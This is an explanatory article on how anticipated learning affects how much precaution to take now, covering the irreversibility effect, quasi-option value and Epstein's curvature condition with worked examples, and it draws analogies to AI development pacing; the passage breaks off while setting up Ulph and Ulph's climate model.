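# When Expecting to Learn Justifies Less Caution Now: The Irreversibility Effect and Its Exceptions, from Environmental Economics to AI

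## What does it mean for expected learning to change how careful to be now?

People often have to decide how much of a danger to accept before they know how serious it is. Economists have asked whether people should take more or less precaution now if they expect better information to arrive before their next decision. Anticipated learning is that expectation. Precaution means choosing a lower exposure to the danger now, for example by emitting less carbon dioxide or deploying an AI system more slowly.

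The first answers came from environmental economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that expecting to learn more lowers the exposure we should accept today if we can't undo it later, a result economists call the irreversibility effect. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, built a general method for comparing decisions with and without expected learning, and found problems in which learning could justify either more or less caution now. By the 1990s some economists were using the irreversibility effect to argue that countries should cut greenhouse gases more if better information might come than if it could not. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, challenged that inference.

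Suppose a government is setting limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Its scientists cannot yet tell how much damage warming will do, but they expect to know more in twenty years. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) quotes a 1995 passage from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that describes two risks. The government may cut emissions fast, scrapping power stations early, and then learn that it had no need to. Or it may delay and have to cut much faster later, which would also force it to scrap equipment early.

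AI companies face a similar choice. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that the company had moved pretraining, the first large stage of building its next Claude model, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that no specific incident prompted the decision. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. It can also decide again, and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as ready to delay further if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

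The delay does not show whether expecting to learn more made Anthropic more or less cautious, because the company also used the time for protective work. To isolate the effect of expected learning, we would have to ask what Anthropic would have done in November if it had expected to know no more about the danger in January.

### The two-stage framework

Most of the literature uses one simple model. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, set it out in a form that fits both cases:

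1. The decision-maker chooses exposure now, a. The severity of the danger, x, is unknown, and the decision-maker holds a belief p about it, that is, a probability for each possible severity.
2. A signal arrives, such as a scientific finding or a safety test.
3. The decision-maker revises the belief p in the light of the signal.
4. The decision-maker chooses exposure later, b.

The final payoff depends on x, a and b. Salanié and Treich write j(a, p) for the value function, the best payoff still attainable later, given today's exposure a and the belief p then held:

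j(a, p) = the maximum over b of the expected payoff, with x distributed according to p.

At the first stage the decision-maker does not know which signal will come, so the best a is the one with the highest average of j(a, p) over all the beliefs that might follow.

The revision in step 3 follows Bayes' rule. The new probability that the danger is severe equals the old probability times the chance of this signal if the danger is severe, divided by the overall chance of this signal. Suppose the probability today is 50%, and a test raises an alarm in 60% of severe cases and 40% of mild ones. After an alarm, the probability becomes (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 60%. Without an alarm, it becomes 40%.

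Bayes' rule also implies that the possible later beliefs average out to today's belief. Here the two results are equally likely, and the average of 40% and 60% is 50%. This rules out arguing for caution on the grounds that research will probably reveal a larger danger, because anyone who expects that on balance should already hold the higher belief today.

The effect of anticipated learning is the difference in the best a between two worlds with the same payoffs, available choices and current belief p. In one world, the decision-maker will receive a poor signal or none before choosing b, and in the other, a better signal. Gollier and colleagues describe their own pair of economies this way: "The risk is the same in each economy; only the experts differ." Anticipated learning calls for more precaution if the best a is lower in the better-informed world, and justifies less if it is higher.

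The basic model makes two simplifications that matter for AI. First, it assumes that the signal arrives with time regardless of exposure, which economists call learning by waiting. Some harms may come to light only through use, and Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that such learning by doing generally favours faster adoption. Second, the model treats x as a fact that the decision-maker can discover but not change. Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since developers' choices change the size of the risk. The model partly addresses this objection because harm depends on a and b as well as on x, but it would need another variable for protective work that makes the technology itself safer.

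### What makes one signal more informative than another

Suppose again that we put the chance that the danger is severe at 50%. A weak signal will move that belief to 40% or 60%, and a strong signal will move it to 10% or 90%, with equal chances in each case. Both leave the average at 50%, but the strong signal spreads later beliefs more widely around it. Gollier and colleagues vary information in the same way in their simulations, from a signal that leaves the belief unchanged to one that moves it to 30% or 70%.

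The formal definition goes back to the statistician David Blackwell. One signal is more informative than another if every decision-maker, whatever their payoffs, would do at least as well with it. Blackwell's theorem shows that this is equivalent to the wider spread of beliefs. Another equivalent test is whether one can produce the less informative signal by adding noise to the more informative one. In the example, suppose a messenger passes on the strong signal correctly with probability 5/8 and reverses it with probability 3/8. The belief is then 5/8 × 90% + 3/8 × 10% = 60% after a message of alarm and 40% after a reassuring one, the same as with the weak signal.

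Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked. A test might prove the danger severe one time in ten and otherwise lower the belief that it is severe from 50% to about 44%. This test is better than the 40%-or-60% signal for someone who would change course only on proof, but worse for someone who would change course once the belief fell to 42%. Results about "more information" do not cover such pairs, so calling a future study "better" is not enough to apply them.

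### Three questions that look the same

Information never hurts a single decision-maker. Suppose exposure at the second stage earns $45 million and causes a loss of $100 million if the danger is severe, while avoiding exposure earns nothing. If the decision-maker believes the danger is severe with probability p, the expected value of exposure is 45 − 100p million dollars.

| Signal before the second choice | Later beliefs | Best payoff after each | Average |
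|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | 40% or 60% | 5 or 0 | 2.5 |
| Strong | 10% or 90% | 35 or 0 | 17.5 |

The average cannot fall, because the decision-maker can ignore the signal and choose as before. Salanié and Treich derive the same conclusion from the shape of the value function. For any fixed b, the expected payoff is a straight line in p, and j(a, p) is the highest of these lines at each p. It therefore curves upwards, and spreading out the beliefs cannot lower its average. The argument can fail when rivals react to what the decision-maker knows.

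Information has value at every level of exposure a, but whether it strengthens the case for a low or a high a depends on where it adds most. Suppose that without learning, low exposure is worth 20 and high exposure 24. If learning adds 10 to the value of low exposure and 4 to that of high exposure, low exposure becomes the better choice, at 30 against 28. If the gains are swapped, high exposure remains better and its lead grows from 4 to 10, at 34 against 24.

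**Does more risk call for more caution?** More risk means a wider range of possible damage today, such as equal chances of 0 or 100 instead of 20 or 80. More information doesn't change today's risk, but it means that more of that risk will be resolved before the next choice. Epstein showed that there is no general relationship between how a smaller risk and earlier news change behaviour, even though a risk-averse person welcomes both.

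In one of his models, a household saves at an uncertain return. If no news would come before its second decision, reducing the risk changes its first-period saving in the same direction as bringing news forward. In another model, a firm orders machinery before it knows the price of its product and hires workers later. If the firm learns the price before hiring, reducing the risk and bringing news forward change the machinery order in opposite directions. If no news comes before hiring, reducing the risk does not affect the order, because only the average price matters to the firm. Evidence that people become more cautious when a danger grows more uncertain is therefore weak evidence about how they respond when they expect to learn more.

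**Should one wait?** This question compares actions within a single world. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now at a cost it cannot recover, run a limited pilot, or wait. Waiting has value because it lets the firm see how far AI has advanced before paying. A firm might rightly wait in both the better-informed and the worse-informed world, or in neither. The best action can also be a matter of degree. A regulator who would allow 80 deployments without anticipated learning and 70 with it is more cautious when learning is expected, but does not wait in either case. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about a technology's risks over time. But gradual adoption in a world with learning does not by itself show that learning is the reason to go slowly.

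### Two opposing forces

The government in the earlier example expects to know the damage from warming in twenty years. It will cut emissions sharply if the news is bad and relax if it is good. Because it may correct course later, a severe danger is less likely to coincide with continued high emissions, so an extra tonne emitted today does less expected harm. This reasoning supports what Gollier and colleagues call a "learn then act" strategy and favours a higher *a*.

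But present exposure may remove the chance to correct. In the numerical example, a company that had committed itself at the first stage to second-stage exposure would expect to lose 5 without a signal. With the strong signal it would gain 35 or lose 45, which still averages to a loss of 5. The signal is therefore worth nothing to this company, although it is worth 17.5 to a company free to choose. The extra value of keeping a choice open so that later information can be used is called quasi-option value, and it favours a lower value of a. Attitudes to risk also matter. A better-informed government will vary its later emissions more, and the balance depends partly on its prudence, which is how strongly it holds back today when the future becomes riskier.

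The word "irreversible" can describe either side of this conflict. Exposure is irreversible when the decision-maker cannot later take it back. Epstein's example is a planner who can pave farmland for highways but can never turn a highway back into a farm. If a is the area paved now and b the total area paved later, then b cannot be smaller than a. With greenhouse gases, b stands for new emissions, which cannot fall below zero, so the accumulated stock shrinks no faster than it decays naturally. Such a limit affects today's choice only if bad news might make the decision-maker want to cross it. Gollier and colleagues thought this rather unlikely for the climate, however long the gases persist.

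Irreversibility of investment in protection means that the decision-maker cannot recover money or effort already spent on reducing the danger. A power company that installs scrubbers to clean its exhaust gases cannot get the cost back if the pollution proves harmless. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, weighed the two kinds of irreversibility against each other. A country may want to emit less today because the damage could be permanent, or to invest less in pollution control because the equipment could be wasted. In the notation above, such equipment puts a ceiling on b, so a low a now commits the country to low exposure later, even if the news is good.

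Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, argues that unrecoverable costs are a reason to wait for information before adopting an environmental policy, while lasting damage is a reason to adopt it now. A cost-benefit calculation will favour adoption too much if it ignores that the costs can't be recovered, and too little if it ignores that the damage is lasting.

Both kinds arise with AI. If someone steals or publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, its developer cannot get the copies back. Protective measures can also be partly irreversible. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work that advances its models to projects that include alignment, and although it could move them back, it could not recover the lost weeks. Governments face the problem on a larger scale. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety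 Report 2026*, call it an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable. The risk of entrenchment is small if a legislature can easily repeal the rule, and the risk from waiting is small if people can quickly repair the harm.

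## Why does learning favour caution in the classic case?

The classic results cover irreversible exposure but not money sunk in protection. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began by objecting that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain costs as known. They found that in certain important cases uncertainty lowers the net benefit of an activity that harms the environment, so an efficient policy will generally restrict that activity.

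Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a planned highway around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners often compare projects as if each uncertain benefit were certain to equal its average. Henry proved that this shortcut makes them choose irreversible projects too often, even if they are risk-neutral, caring only about the average payoff. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested Henry's result experimentally and found strong support for it.

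Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate both models as a choice about how much of a tract of wild land to develop in each of two periods. They assume that:

- Development is permanent.
- The planner knows the benefits of developing now, but not the benefits of developing or preserving later.
- Benefits rise in proportion to the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop everything or nothing.
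- All learning is learning by waiting. It might come from research into the medicinal properties of a wild species, which does not require anyone to clear the species' habitat.

They then compare a planner who learns nothing before the second period with one who learns everything. The planner who expects to learn is never more willing to develop now, and is sometimes less willing.

### A site worth 0 or 5

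Suppose the owner of a wild site can develop it now or leave it alone for one period. Developing now earns an extra D million dollars this period. Next period, a developed site is worth $3 million, and a preserved site is worth either $0 or $5 million with equal chance. The owner can still develop a preserved site next period, but can never restore a developed one.

Developing now is worth D + 3 whether or not the owner will learn anything, but the value of preserving the site now depends on learning.

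Without learning, the owner must decide next period using averages. Keeping the site is worth 2.5 on average and developing it is worth 3, so the owner will develop it then and get 3. Waiting gains nothing and loses D, so the owner should develop now whenever D is above 0.

If the owner expects to learn the site's value, she can wait, then develop the site if it proves worthless and keep it if it is worth 5. The average payoff from waiting is (3 + 5) / 2 = 4. Developing now yields D + 3, which is more than 4 only if D is above 1. If D is 0.4, for example, the owner should preserve the site for now if she expects to learn its value, but develop it immediately if she doesn't.

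The quasi-option value is the amount that learning adds to the value of preserving now, which is 4 − 3 = 1. It also equals the average loss to an owner who develops early. If the preserved site would have been worthless, the owner loses nothing, because developing was the right choice anyway. If it would have been worth 5, the owner loses 2, so the average loss is 1.

A weaker signal gives a smaller quasi-option value. Let p be the probability the owner assigns to the preserved site being worth 5. Next period, keeping the site is worth 5p on average and developing it is worth 3, so the owner will choose whichever is worth more.

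| Signal before the second choice | Later values of p | Best payoff after each | Average | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Very weak | 40% or 60% | 3 or 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Weak | 30% or 70% | 3 or 3.5 | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Strong | 10% or 90% | 3 or 4.5 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| Perfect | 0% or 100% | 3 or 5 | 4 | 1 |

The very weak signal has no value because it cannot raise p above 60%, the level above which keeping the site is worthwhile. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, finds the same condition in a model with many periods, where better information favours preservation only if some possible news would lead the owner to develop more and some would lead the owner to stop. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* likewise warns that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve our ignorance.

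Graham-Tomasi applies the argument to research into the value of tropical rainforests. The prospect of better research is a reason to conserve more forest now, even though the research may show that the forests are worth less than we think.

Fisher and Hanemann also work through a larger example, which they describe as partly hypothetical. Researchers had found a perennial wild relative of corn in a remote mountain region of Mexico, and breeders hoped to use it to grow corn more cheaply. Fisher and Hanemann ask how much it would have been worth, before the discovery, to keep open the option of preserving the plant's habitat. They assume a 25% chance that preservation would bring any benefit, with a maximum of $6.82 billion. On their assumptions, the expected future benefit is $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development.

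The quasi-option value is still $0.328 billion. A planner should therefore develop the land only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount, whereas a planner who ignored learning would develop for any excess. The result depends on the assumed probabilities, but it shows that quasi-option value can be large even when preservation will probably prove to be the worse choice.

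### What quasi-option value measures

Arrow and Fisher introduced quasi-option value to correct the mistake of ignoring learning. An analyst who makes this mistake values the preserved site at 3 instead of 4, and so recommends development too readily. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the correction as a notional tax on development. Here, a tax of 1 on developing the site now makes the comparison correct. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had made this mistake by replacing uncertain benefits with their averages.

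An analyst who has already valued the preserved site at 4 would count quasi-option value twice by adding another 1 for it. In their 1985 note, Fisher and Hanemann agree with the economist A. Myrick Freeman that quasi-option value is a result of a properly structured analysis, not a separate benefit to add to it.

They disagree with Freeman about whether quasi-option value can be negative, and argue that he confused it with the net benefit of preserving. In the site example, the net benefit of preserving with learning is 4 − (D + 3), or 1 − D. If D is 2, this is −1 and the owner should develop at once. The quasi-option value is still 1, but the immediate gain outweighs it. Arrow and Fisher held that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which the planner should then weigh against its costs as usual. They never claimed that a planner should always avoid irreversible actions.

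Quasi-option value also differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. Suppose again that D is 0.4. Without learning, the owner develops now and gets 3.4. With learning, the owner preserves the site and gets 4 on average, so learning is worth 0.6. The quasi-option value is 1 because it compares preserving with learning to preserving without it, although the owner would not preserve the site without learning. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, analysed how the two values are related, and Fisher and Hanemann describe quasi-option value as a conditional value of information. Quasi-option value is never smaller than the overall value of information when the choice is all or nothing. Hanemann warns that some of his conclusions need modifying if the owner can develop any fraction of the site.

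Investment theorists use another measure, the value of being able to postpone an investment, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made standard. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, treats this value and quasi-option value as separate concepts, whereas Fisher argues that they are equivalent. In the site example, they are equal only if the owner would preserve the site now even without learning. When D is 0.4, being able to postpone development and learn is worth 4 − 3.4 = 0.6, while the quasi-option value is 1.

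### Why it is not a premium for disliking risk

Quasi-option value is different from the extra amount that a cautious person would pay to avoid a gamble, but people often mix them up, and the name makes them easy to confuse. In 1964 the economist Burton Weisbrod used "option value" for the extra value of keeping a good available, such as a park, when people are unsure whether they will want it. Later research traced that value to risk aversion and found that it could be positive or negative. Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" to mark the difference, but as Fisher notes, later writers sometimes dropped it.

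The owner in the site example is risk-neutral, so every figure is a plain average. The quasi-option value arises because an owner who knows the site's value can choose better. Choosing the best option for each possible value gives an average payoff of 4, while the best choice made without knowing the value gives an average of 3.

Risk aversion would make this owner slightly less willing to wait, because the payoff from waiting depends on the news, while the payoff from developing now is certain. Suppose the owner values money by its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Developing now gives D + 3, while preserving with learning gives an equal chance of 3 or 5. To this owner, that chance is worth the same as about 3.94 for certain, so the owner will develop if D is above 0.94 instead of 1.

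Attitudes to risk can still matter. Salanié and Treich agree with Dixit that the value of waiting "has nothing to do with risk-aversion", since waiting can be valuable even to someone who isn't risk-averse. But they object to inferring from this that risk aversion has no influence on how expected learning changes today's choice.

### The assumptions behind the result

In the notation of the two-stage framework, a is the share of the site developed now, b is the total share developed by next period, and x is the value of the preserved site, which development would destroy. The payoff in the classic case has the form

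u(a, x) + v(b, x), with b no smaller than a.

In the site example, u is Da and v is 3b + x(1 − b). Payoffs are separable because the site's value next period depends only on how much of it is developed by then, not on when the owner developed it. Today's choice affects the future only by removing some later choices.

Salanié and Treich give a short proof that learning can then never raise the best a. It also covers partial development and signals that are less than perfect, provided that extra development brings constant or diminishing returns. The proof looks at what the owner gains by raising a slightly:

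1. The immediate gain is the average of u_a(a, x), the extra payoff now from a little more a. Better information later does not change this average.
2. The later effect depends on the belief p that the owner will hold. If the owner will want to develop more than a anyway, a slightly higher a makes no difference. If the owner will want to have developed less, the constraint holds b at a, and the extra development does harm. The harm is the average of v_b(a, x), the extra later payoff from a little more b, which is negative in this case.
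3. Putting the two cases together, the later effect is whichever is smaller, zero or the average of v_b(a, x).
4. For any given a, the average of v_b(a, x) is a straight line in p. The smaller of a straight line and zero is flat on one side and slopes down on the other. When a more informative signal spreads the later beliefs around the same average, the average of such a function can fall but cannot rise.
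5. A more informative signal therefore lowers the gain from raising a, or leaves it unchanged, whatever the starting level of a. The best a cannot go up.

In the site example, the immediate gain is D and the average of v_b is 3 − 5p. Without learning, p is 50% and the average is 0.5, so the later effect is 0 and the total gain from developing now is D. With perfect learning, the average will be 3 or −2, so the later effect is 0 or −2, which averages to −1. The total gain is then D − 1, so the owner should develop now only if D is above 1, as before.

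This proof depends on the constraint that a developed site cannot be restored. Suppose the owner could restore it next period at no cost. A site developed now would also be worth 4 on average with learning, because the owner would restore it if preservation proved to be worth 5. So the owner should develop now whenever D is above 0, with or without learning. Expected learning has no effect on a when payoffs are separable and today's choice does not limit later ones.

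The proof also fails if today's choice changes what later choices are worth. Suppose the owner cannot develop the site this period but can cut a road into it. The road does damage worth 0.3 now and leaves next period's choices open. If the preserved site turns out to be worth 5, the road raises its value to 5.8 because visitors can reach it. Without learning, the owner would develop the site next period for 3, since keeping it would be worth only 2.9 on average even with the road, so the road would be a waste. With learning, the road raises the average payoff from 4 to (3 + 5.8) / 2 = 4.4, which more than covers the damage. Expected learning therefore justifies more exposure, which is why Epstein regarded separable payoffs as a serious limitation of the classic result.

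The constraint must also be absolute. Requiring b to be at least as large as a is like setting an infinite cost on restoring any of the developed site and no adjustment cost on developing more. If the cost of adjusting rises gradually instead, Salanié and Treich show that expected learning can raise or lower a, even when the rest of the payoff is separable.

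## What general condition decides the direction?

Epstein found a more general condition, which also covers cases like the road, where payoffs are not separable. If we plot the value of a little more exposure today against the beliefs the decision-maker might later hold, the direction depends on whether the curve bends downwards or upwards.

### Deriving the condition

The slope of the value function j(a, p) in a, written j_a(a, p), is the gain from slightly more exposure today if the decision-maker goes on to hold belief p and chooses the best b for it. It includes the immediate gain and any effect on later payoffs.

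At the best a, this gain averages to zero:

average of j_a(a, p) over the possible later beliefs = 0.

Let a₀ be the best exposure when the decision-maker expects a poor signal. A better signal spreads the later beliefs more widely around the same average and changes nothing else in the equation. What happens next depends on the shape of j_a:

- If j_a is concave in p, meaning that it bends downwards like an arch, the wider spread lowers its average or leaves it unchanged. At a₀ the average gain from more exposure is now zero or negative, so the best a is a₀ or lower.
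- If j_a is convex in p, meaning that it bends upwards like a bowl, the average rises or stays the same, and the best a is a₀ or higher.
- If j_a is a straight line in p, the average doesn't move and learning has no effect.

Inferring the best a from the average gain assumes that extra exposure brings diminishing gains and that only one a is best.

With two possible severities, p is a single number, so we can plot the gain from developing now against it. In the site example, the gain is D when the owner believes there is a 10% or a 50% chance that the preserved site will be worth 5, and D − 1.5 when she believes the chance is 90%. A straight line from the point at 10% to the point at 90% has height D − 0.75 at 50%, which is the average gain when the owner expects the strong signal. The curve has height D there, which is the gain without a signal. A line joining two points on a concave curve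 never lies above the curve between them, so spreading the beliefs cannot help the case for exposure. If the curve is convex, the line never lies below it, so spreading the beliefs cannot hurt that case.

De Lara (2009), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, explains the same result through the value of information: learning favours a lower a if the better signal is worth less at higher levels of a. This version also works when exposure changes only in discrete steps, so that we can't take a slope. We instead compare a high and a low exposure by looking at how the difference between their value functions curves as p changes. De Lara takes this approach from the economists Robert Jones and Joseph Ostroy.

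### When the curve bends both ways

Suppose again that exposure at the second stage earns a company $45 million and causes a loss of $100 million if the danger is severe. Suppose also that high exposure today would raise the later earnings to $60 million, because the company would already have customers. The extra later value of high exposure today is then

max(60 − 100p, 0) − max(45 − 100p, 0).

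Below p = 45% this equals 15, because the company will continue whether or not it has those customers. Above 60% it equals 0, because the company will stop in either case. Between the two it slopes down, so the curve bends downwards at 45% and upwards at 60%.

| Belief today that the danger is severe | Signal | Later beliefs | Average extra value of high exposure today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | None | 45% | 15 |
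| 45% | Weak | 35% or 55% | 10 |
| 60% | None | 60% | 0 |
| 60% | Weak | 50% or 70% | 5 |

At 45%, a company with high exposure would continue if it expected no signal, and the customers would be worth the full 15. An alarm would cut that to 5, so expecting a signal weakens the case for high exposure. At 60%, the company would stop if it expected no signal, and the customers would be worth nothing. Reassuring news would let it continue and use them, so expecting a signal strengthens the case for high exposure. Two companies that disagree only about how likely the danger is can therefore have reason to respond in opposite ways to the prospect of research.

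In Epstein's theorem, the direction is "ambiguous" when j_a is neither concave nor convex. This means there are a belief, a more informative signal and two less informative signals such that the best a under the more informative signal is lower than under one of the others and higher than under the other. The payoffs alone then don't determine the direction, but anyone who knows today's belief and the signals can still calculate it by averaging.

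This also helps with a disagreement about whether the condition is necessary. Gollier and colleagues, like Salanié and Treich, state it as an "if and only if". Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, object that it is only sufficient. They are right about any single problem. In the first half of the table, learning favours caution even though the curve is not concave. But the curvature condition is necessary if the answer must hold for every starting belief and every pair of signals that Blackwell's test can rank.

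### An irreversible commitment that learning increases

Epstein applies the condition to the firm that orders machinery before it hires workers. The firm chooses its capital a, receives a signal about the output price x, and then hires labour b. It cannot add to its capital later or sell any of it, so it risks paying for capital it will hardly use if the price is low.

Suppose output equals a^0.25 × b^0.5, and the price is either 1 or 3 with equal chance. Labour costs 1 per unit and capital costs 0.125 per unit. Let m be the average price that the firm expects after the signal. It will choose b to maximise m × a^0.25 × b^0.5 − b, which gives b = m²√a / 4. Substituting this back gives

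j(a, p) = m²√a / 4 − 0.125a, and so j_a(a, p) = m² / (8√a) − 0.125.

If p is the probability of the high price, then m = 1 + 2p. The gain from extra capital depends on the square of m, so it is convex in p, and expecting to learn must increase the optimal amount of capital. Setting the average gain to zero makes √a equal to the average of m².

| Signal before hiring | Later values of p | Expected price m | Average of m² | Best capital a |
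|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Weak | 40% or 60% | 1.8 or 2.2 | 4.04 | 16.3 |
| Strong | 10% or 90% | 1.2 or 2.8 | 4.64 | 21.5 |
| Perfect | 0% or 100% | 1 or 3 | 5 | 25 |

Perfect learning raises the marginal return to capital by 25%, from 4 to 5 in these units, and the best amount of capital by 56%.

Without a signal, the firm hires 4 units of labour whatever the price. With perfect learning and 25 units of capital, it hires 1.25 units if the price is low and 11.25 if it is high. Extra capital makes labour more productive, so it is most useful when the firm hires a lot, and an informed firm hires a lot exactly when its output sells for more. Perfect information is worth 1 to a firm with 16 units of capital and 1.25 to a firm with 25.

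The size of the effect depends on the numbers chosen, but Salanié and Treich confirm that learning raises capital for production functions of this kind, in which output is a product of powers of capital and labour.

Two other models in Epstein's paper help explain why the firm differs from the owner of the wild site. In one, the decision-maker can take an action that leaves nothing to decide later, and expecting a better signal can never make that action more attractive, whatever the payoffs. In the other, a producer can order capital now and more later at a higher price, and it can adjust labour once it knows the price of its output. Later profit depends only on the total capital ordered, so payoffs are separable, and expecting a better signal reduces the initial order. The firm in the worked example cannot order more capital later. It can act on the signal only by changing how much labour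 it hires, and capital makes that adjustment more valuable.

The result reverses if labour can easily replace capital. Using results by the economist Richard Hartman, Epstein compares the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input replaces the other, with 1/(1 − μ). Here μ is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of both inputs. Learning raises capital if the elasticity is below that threshold and lowers it if the elasticity is above. In the worked example, the elasticity is 1 and μ is 0.75, which puts the threshold at 4. If workers could instead do everything that machines do, an extra machine would never be worth more than the wages it saved, however high the price. That ceiling bends j_a downwards, much as the option of developing later does in the site example.

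Epstein concluded that the response to learning is ambiguous in this model. Narain and colleagues reply that the irreversibility effect survives if we measure flexibility by the range of output the firm can produce. With between 1 and 9 units of labour, a firm with 16 units of capital can produce between 2 and 6 units of output, while one with 25 can produce between about 2.2 and 6.7. On this measure, more capital is the more flexible choice, and learning still favours flexibility. But the new measure doesn't change the best a, so someone deciding whether to commit more or less today still gets Epstein's answer.

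### When today's choice enters later welfare

Gollier and colleagues credit Freixas and Laffont (1984), in *On the Irreversibility Effect*, with noticing that the irreversibility effect can go the wrong way when welfare depends directly on the first choice. Epstein's condition helps to explain why. Let U(a, b, x) be the whole payoff, let U_a and U_b be the gains from a little more a and a little more b, and suppose that b cannot be smaller than a. Then, with diminishing returns to b,

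j_a(a, p) = the average of U_a(a, b, x) at the best b, plus whichever is smaller, zero or the average of U_b(a, a, x).

The first part is the direct effect of today's choice. The second is the harm done by the constraint, which is always concave in p and produces the classic result. With separable payoffs, U_a does not depend on b, so its average is linear in p and learning cannot affect it. If U_a does depend on b, news that changes b also changes the value of today's exposure, and the first part can then be convex enough to outweigh the concavity of the second.

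Only the direct effect operates in Epstein's example of a household that divides its wealth between consumption in three periods. Before the household decides how much to save in the second period, it learns about the return on those savings. It can never save later what it consumes now, so expecting to learn gives it a reason to consume less today and carry more wealth forward to take advantage of what it learns. But learning will also make it better off later, which lets it worry less about the future and consume more now.

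Relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as consumption grows, determines which of the two forces is stronger in this model. Suppose first-period savings earn nothing, second-period savings either keep their value or quadruple with equal chance, and the household cares equally about all three periods. With relative risk aversion of 2, perfect learning raises first-period consumption from 35.8% to 36.1% of wealth. With relative risk aversion of 0.5, perfect learning lowers first-period consumption from 23.5% to 23.1%. At 1, the two forces cancel. These changes are tiny compared with the 56% in the firm's case, although both models have two equally likely outcomes and perfect learning.

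Narain and colleagues accept that the household in Epstein's model is a real exception. In that model, relative risk aversion determines both how much the household dislikes risk and how willing it is to move consumption between periods. They ran simulations with preferences that separate the two, and found that learning reduced saving only when the household was reluctant to move consumption between periods. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* likewise attributes the exception to this reluctance.

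Freixas and Laffont also found an exception with separable payoffs. Narain and colleagues report that the pair proved that learning favours keeping options open if the total value of the first choice has a single peak, and then built an example where it has several peaks. In the example, a planner decides how much capacity to keep available and later uses some or all of it. There are two equally likely states of the world. Using b units brings a benefit of 2b in one state and 1 − cos b in the other, where the benefit rises and falls as b increases. Keeping capacity costs nothing up to about 7.9 units and 1.25 for each unit beyond that.

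Without learning, the planner should keep about 8.9 units and use them all, but with perfect learning the planner should keep only 7.9. In this range, extra capacity brings the uninformed planner's choice closer to the top of a wave, so learning would improve that choice less. The earlier proof for separable payoffs doesn't cover this case because it requires constant or diminishing returns. Narain and colleagues consider the example unlike any ordinary economic problem. They show that replacing the later waves with a steadily rising benefit restores the usual result, even though the total value still has more than one peak.

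### Why the condition is hard to apply

The value function is always convex in p, but Epstein's condition concerns how that function changes with a. De Lara points out that this change is a difference between two convex functions, which need not be convex or concave. Even in the example of the company with customers, where each value function is a line that slopes down to zero and then stays flat, the difference is neither convex nor concave.

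De Lara describes one case in which the difference must be convex, where high exposure makes available everything that low exposure does, plus the results of a separate decision. Before the cost of capital, the firm with 25 units earns exactly as much as two firms with 16 units and 1 unit combined, whatever price they expect. The extra capital therefore acts like a second, smaller firm, which also benefits from better information. De Lara concludes that only a restricted class of payoffs has the same direction for every signal.

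Most models have no such shortcut. An analyst has to find the best later choice for every possible belief, work out how the resulting payoff changes with a, and then check how that change varies with the belief. Knowing that exposure is irreversible, or that its harms are uncertain, is not enough to complete any of these steps. In the firm's case, the answer depends on the third derivatives of the production function, which describe how its curvature changes, and few people have intuitions about those. Gollier and colleagues call the condition "not very useful at this stage" for their own problem. Salanié and Treich, who later restated it in terms of the payoff itself, note that researchers usually avoid the difficulty by assuming simple functional forms. Even a simple form may not be enough, since Ulph and Ulph found that their climate model satisfies neither the concave nor the convex condition.

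## How can expected learning raise pollution in a simple model?

The climate model in Ulph and Ulph's 1997 paper has only two periods and one unknown, so we can work out how expecting to learn affects today's emissions. Expecting to learn can raise or lower them, depending on the parameter values.

### The model

A planner chooses emissions a now, learns something about how harmful warming is, and then chooses emissions b. Salanié and Treich write the payoff as

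F(a) + G(b) − xD(a + b).

F and G are the benefits of emitting in each period, such as cheap energy. D is a damage function, and the unknown severity x scales it. Each extra unit of emissions adds less benefit than the one before, while each extra unit of accumulated gas adds more damage. The planner is risk-neutral and learns about x over time, regardless of how much it emits. It can stop emitting later but cannot remove gas from the air, so b cannot be negative.

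This is a stock problem because harm depends on the accumulated total, a + b. Salanié and Treich note that the results would be the same if some of the gas decayed between the periods.

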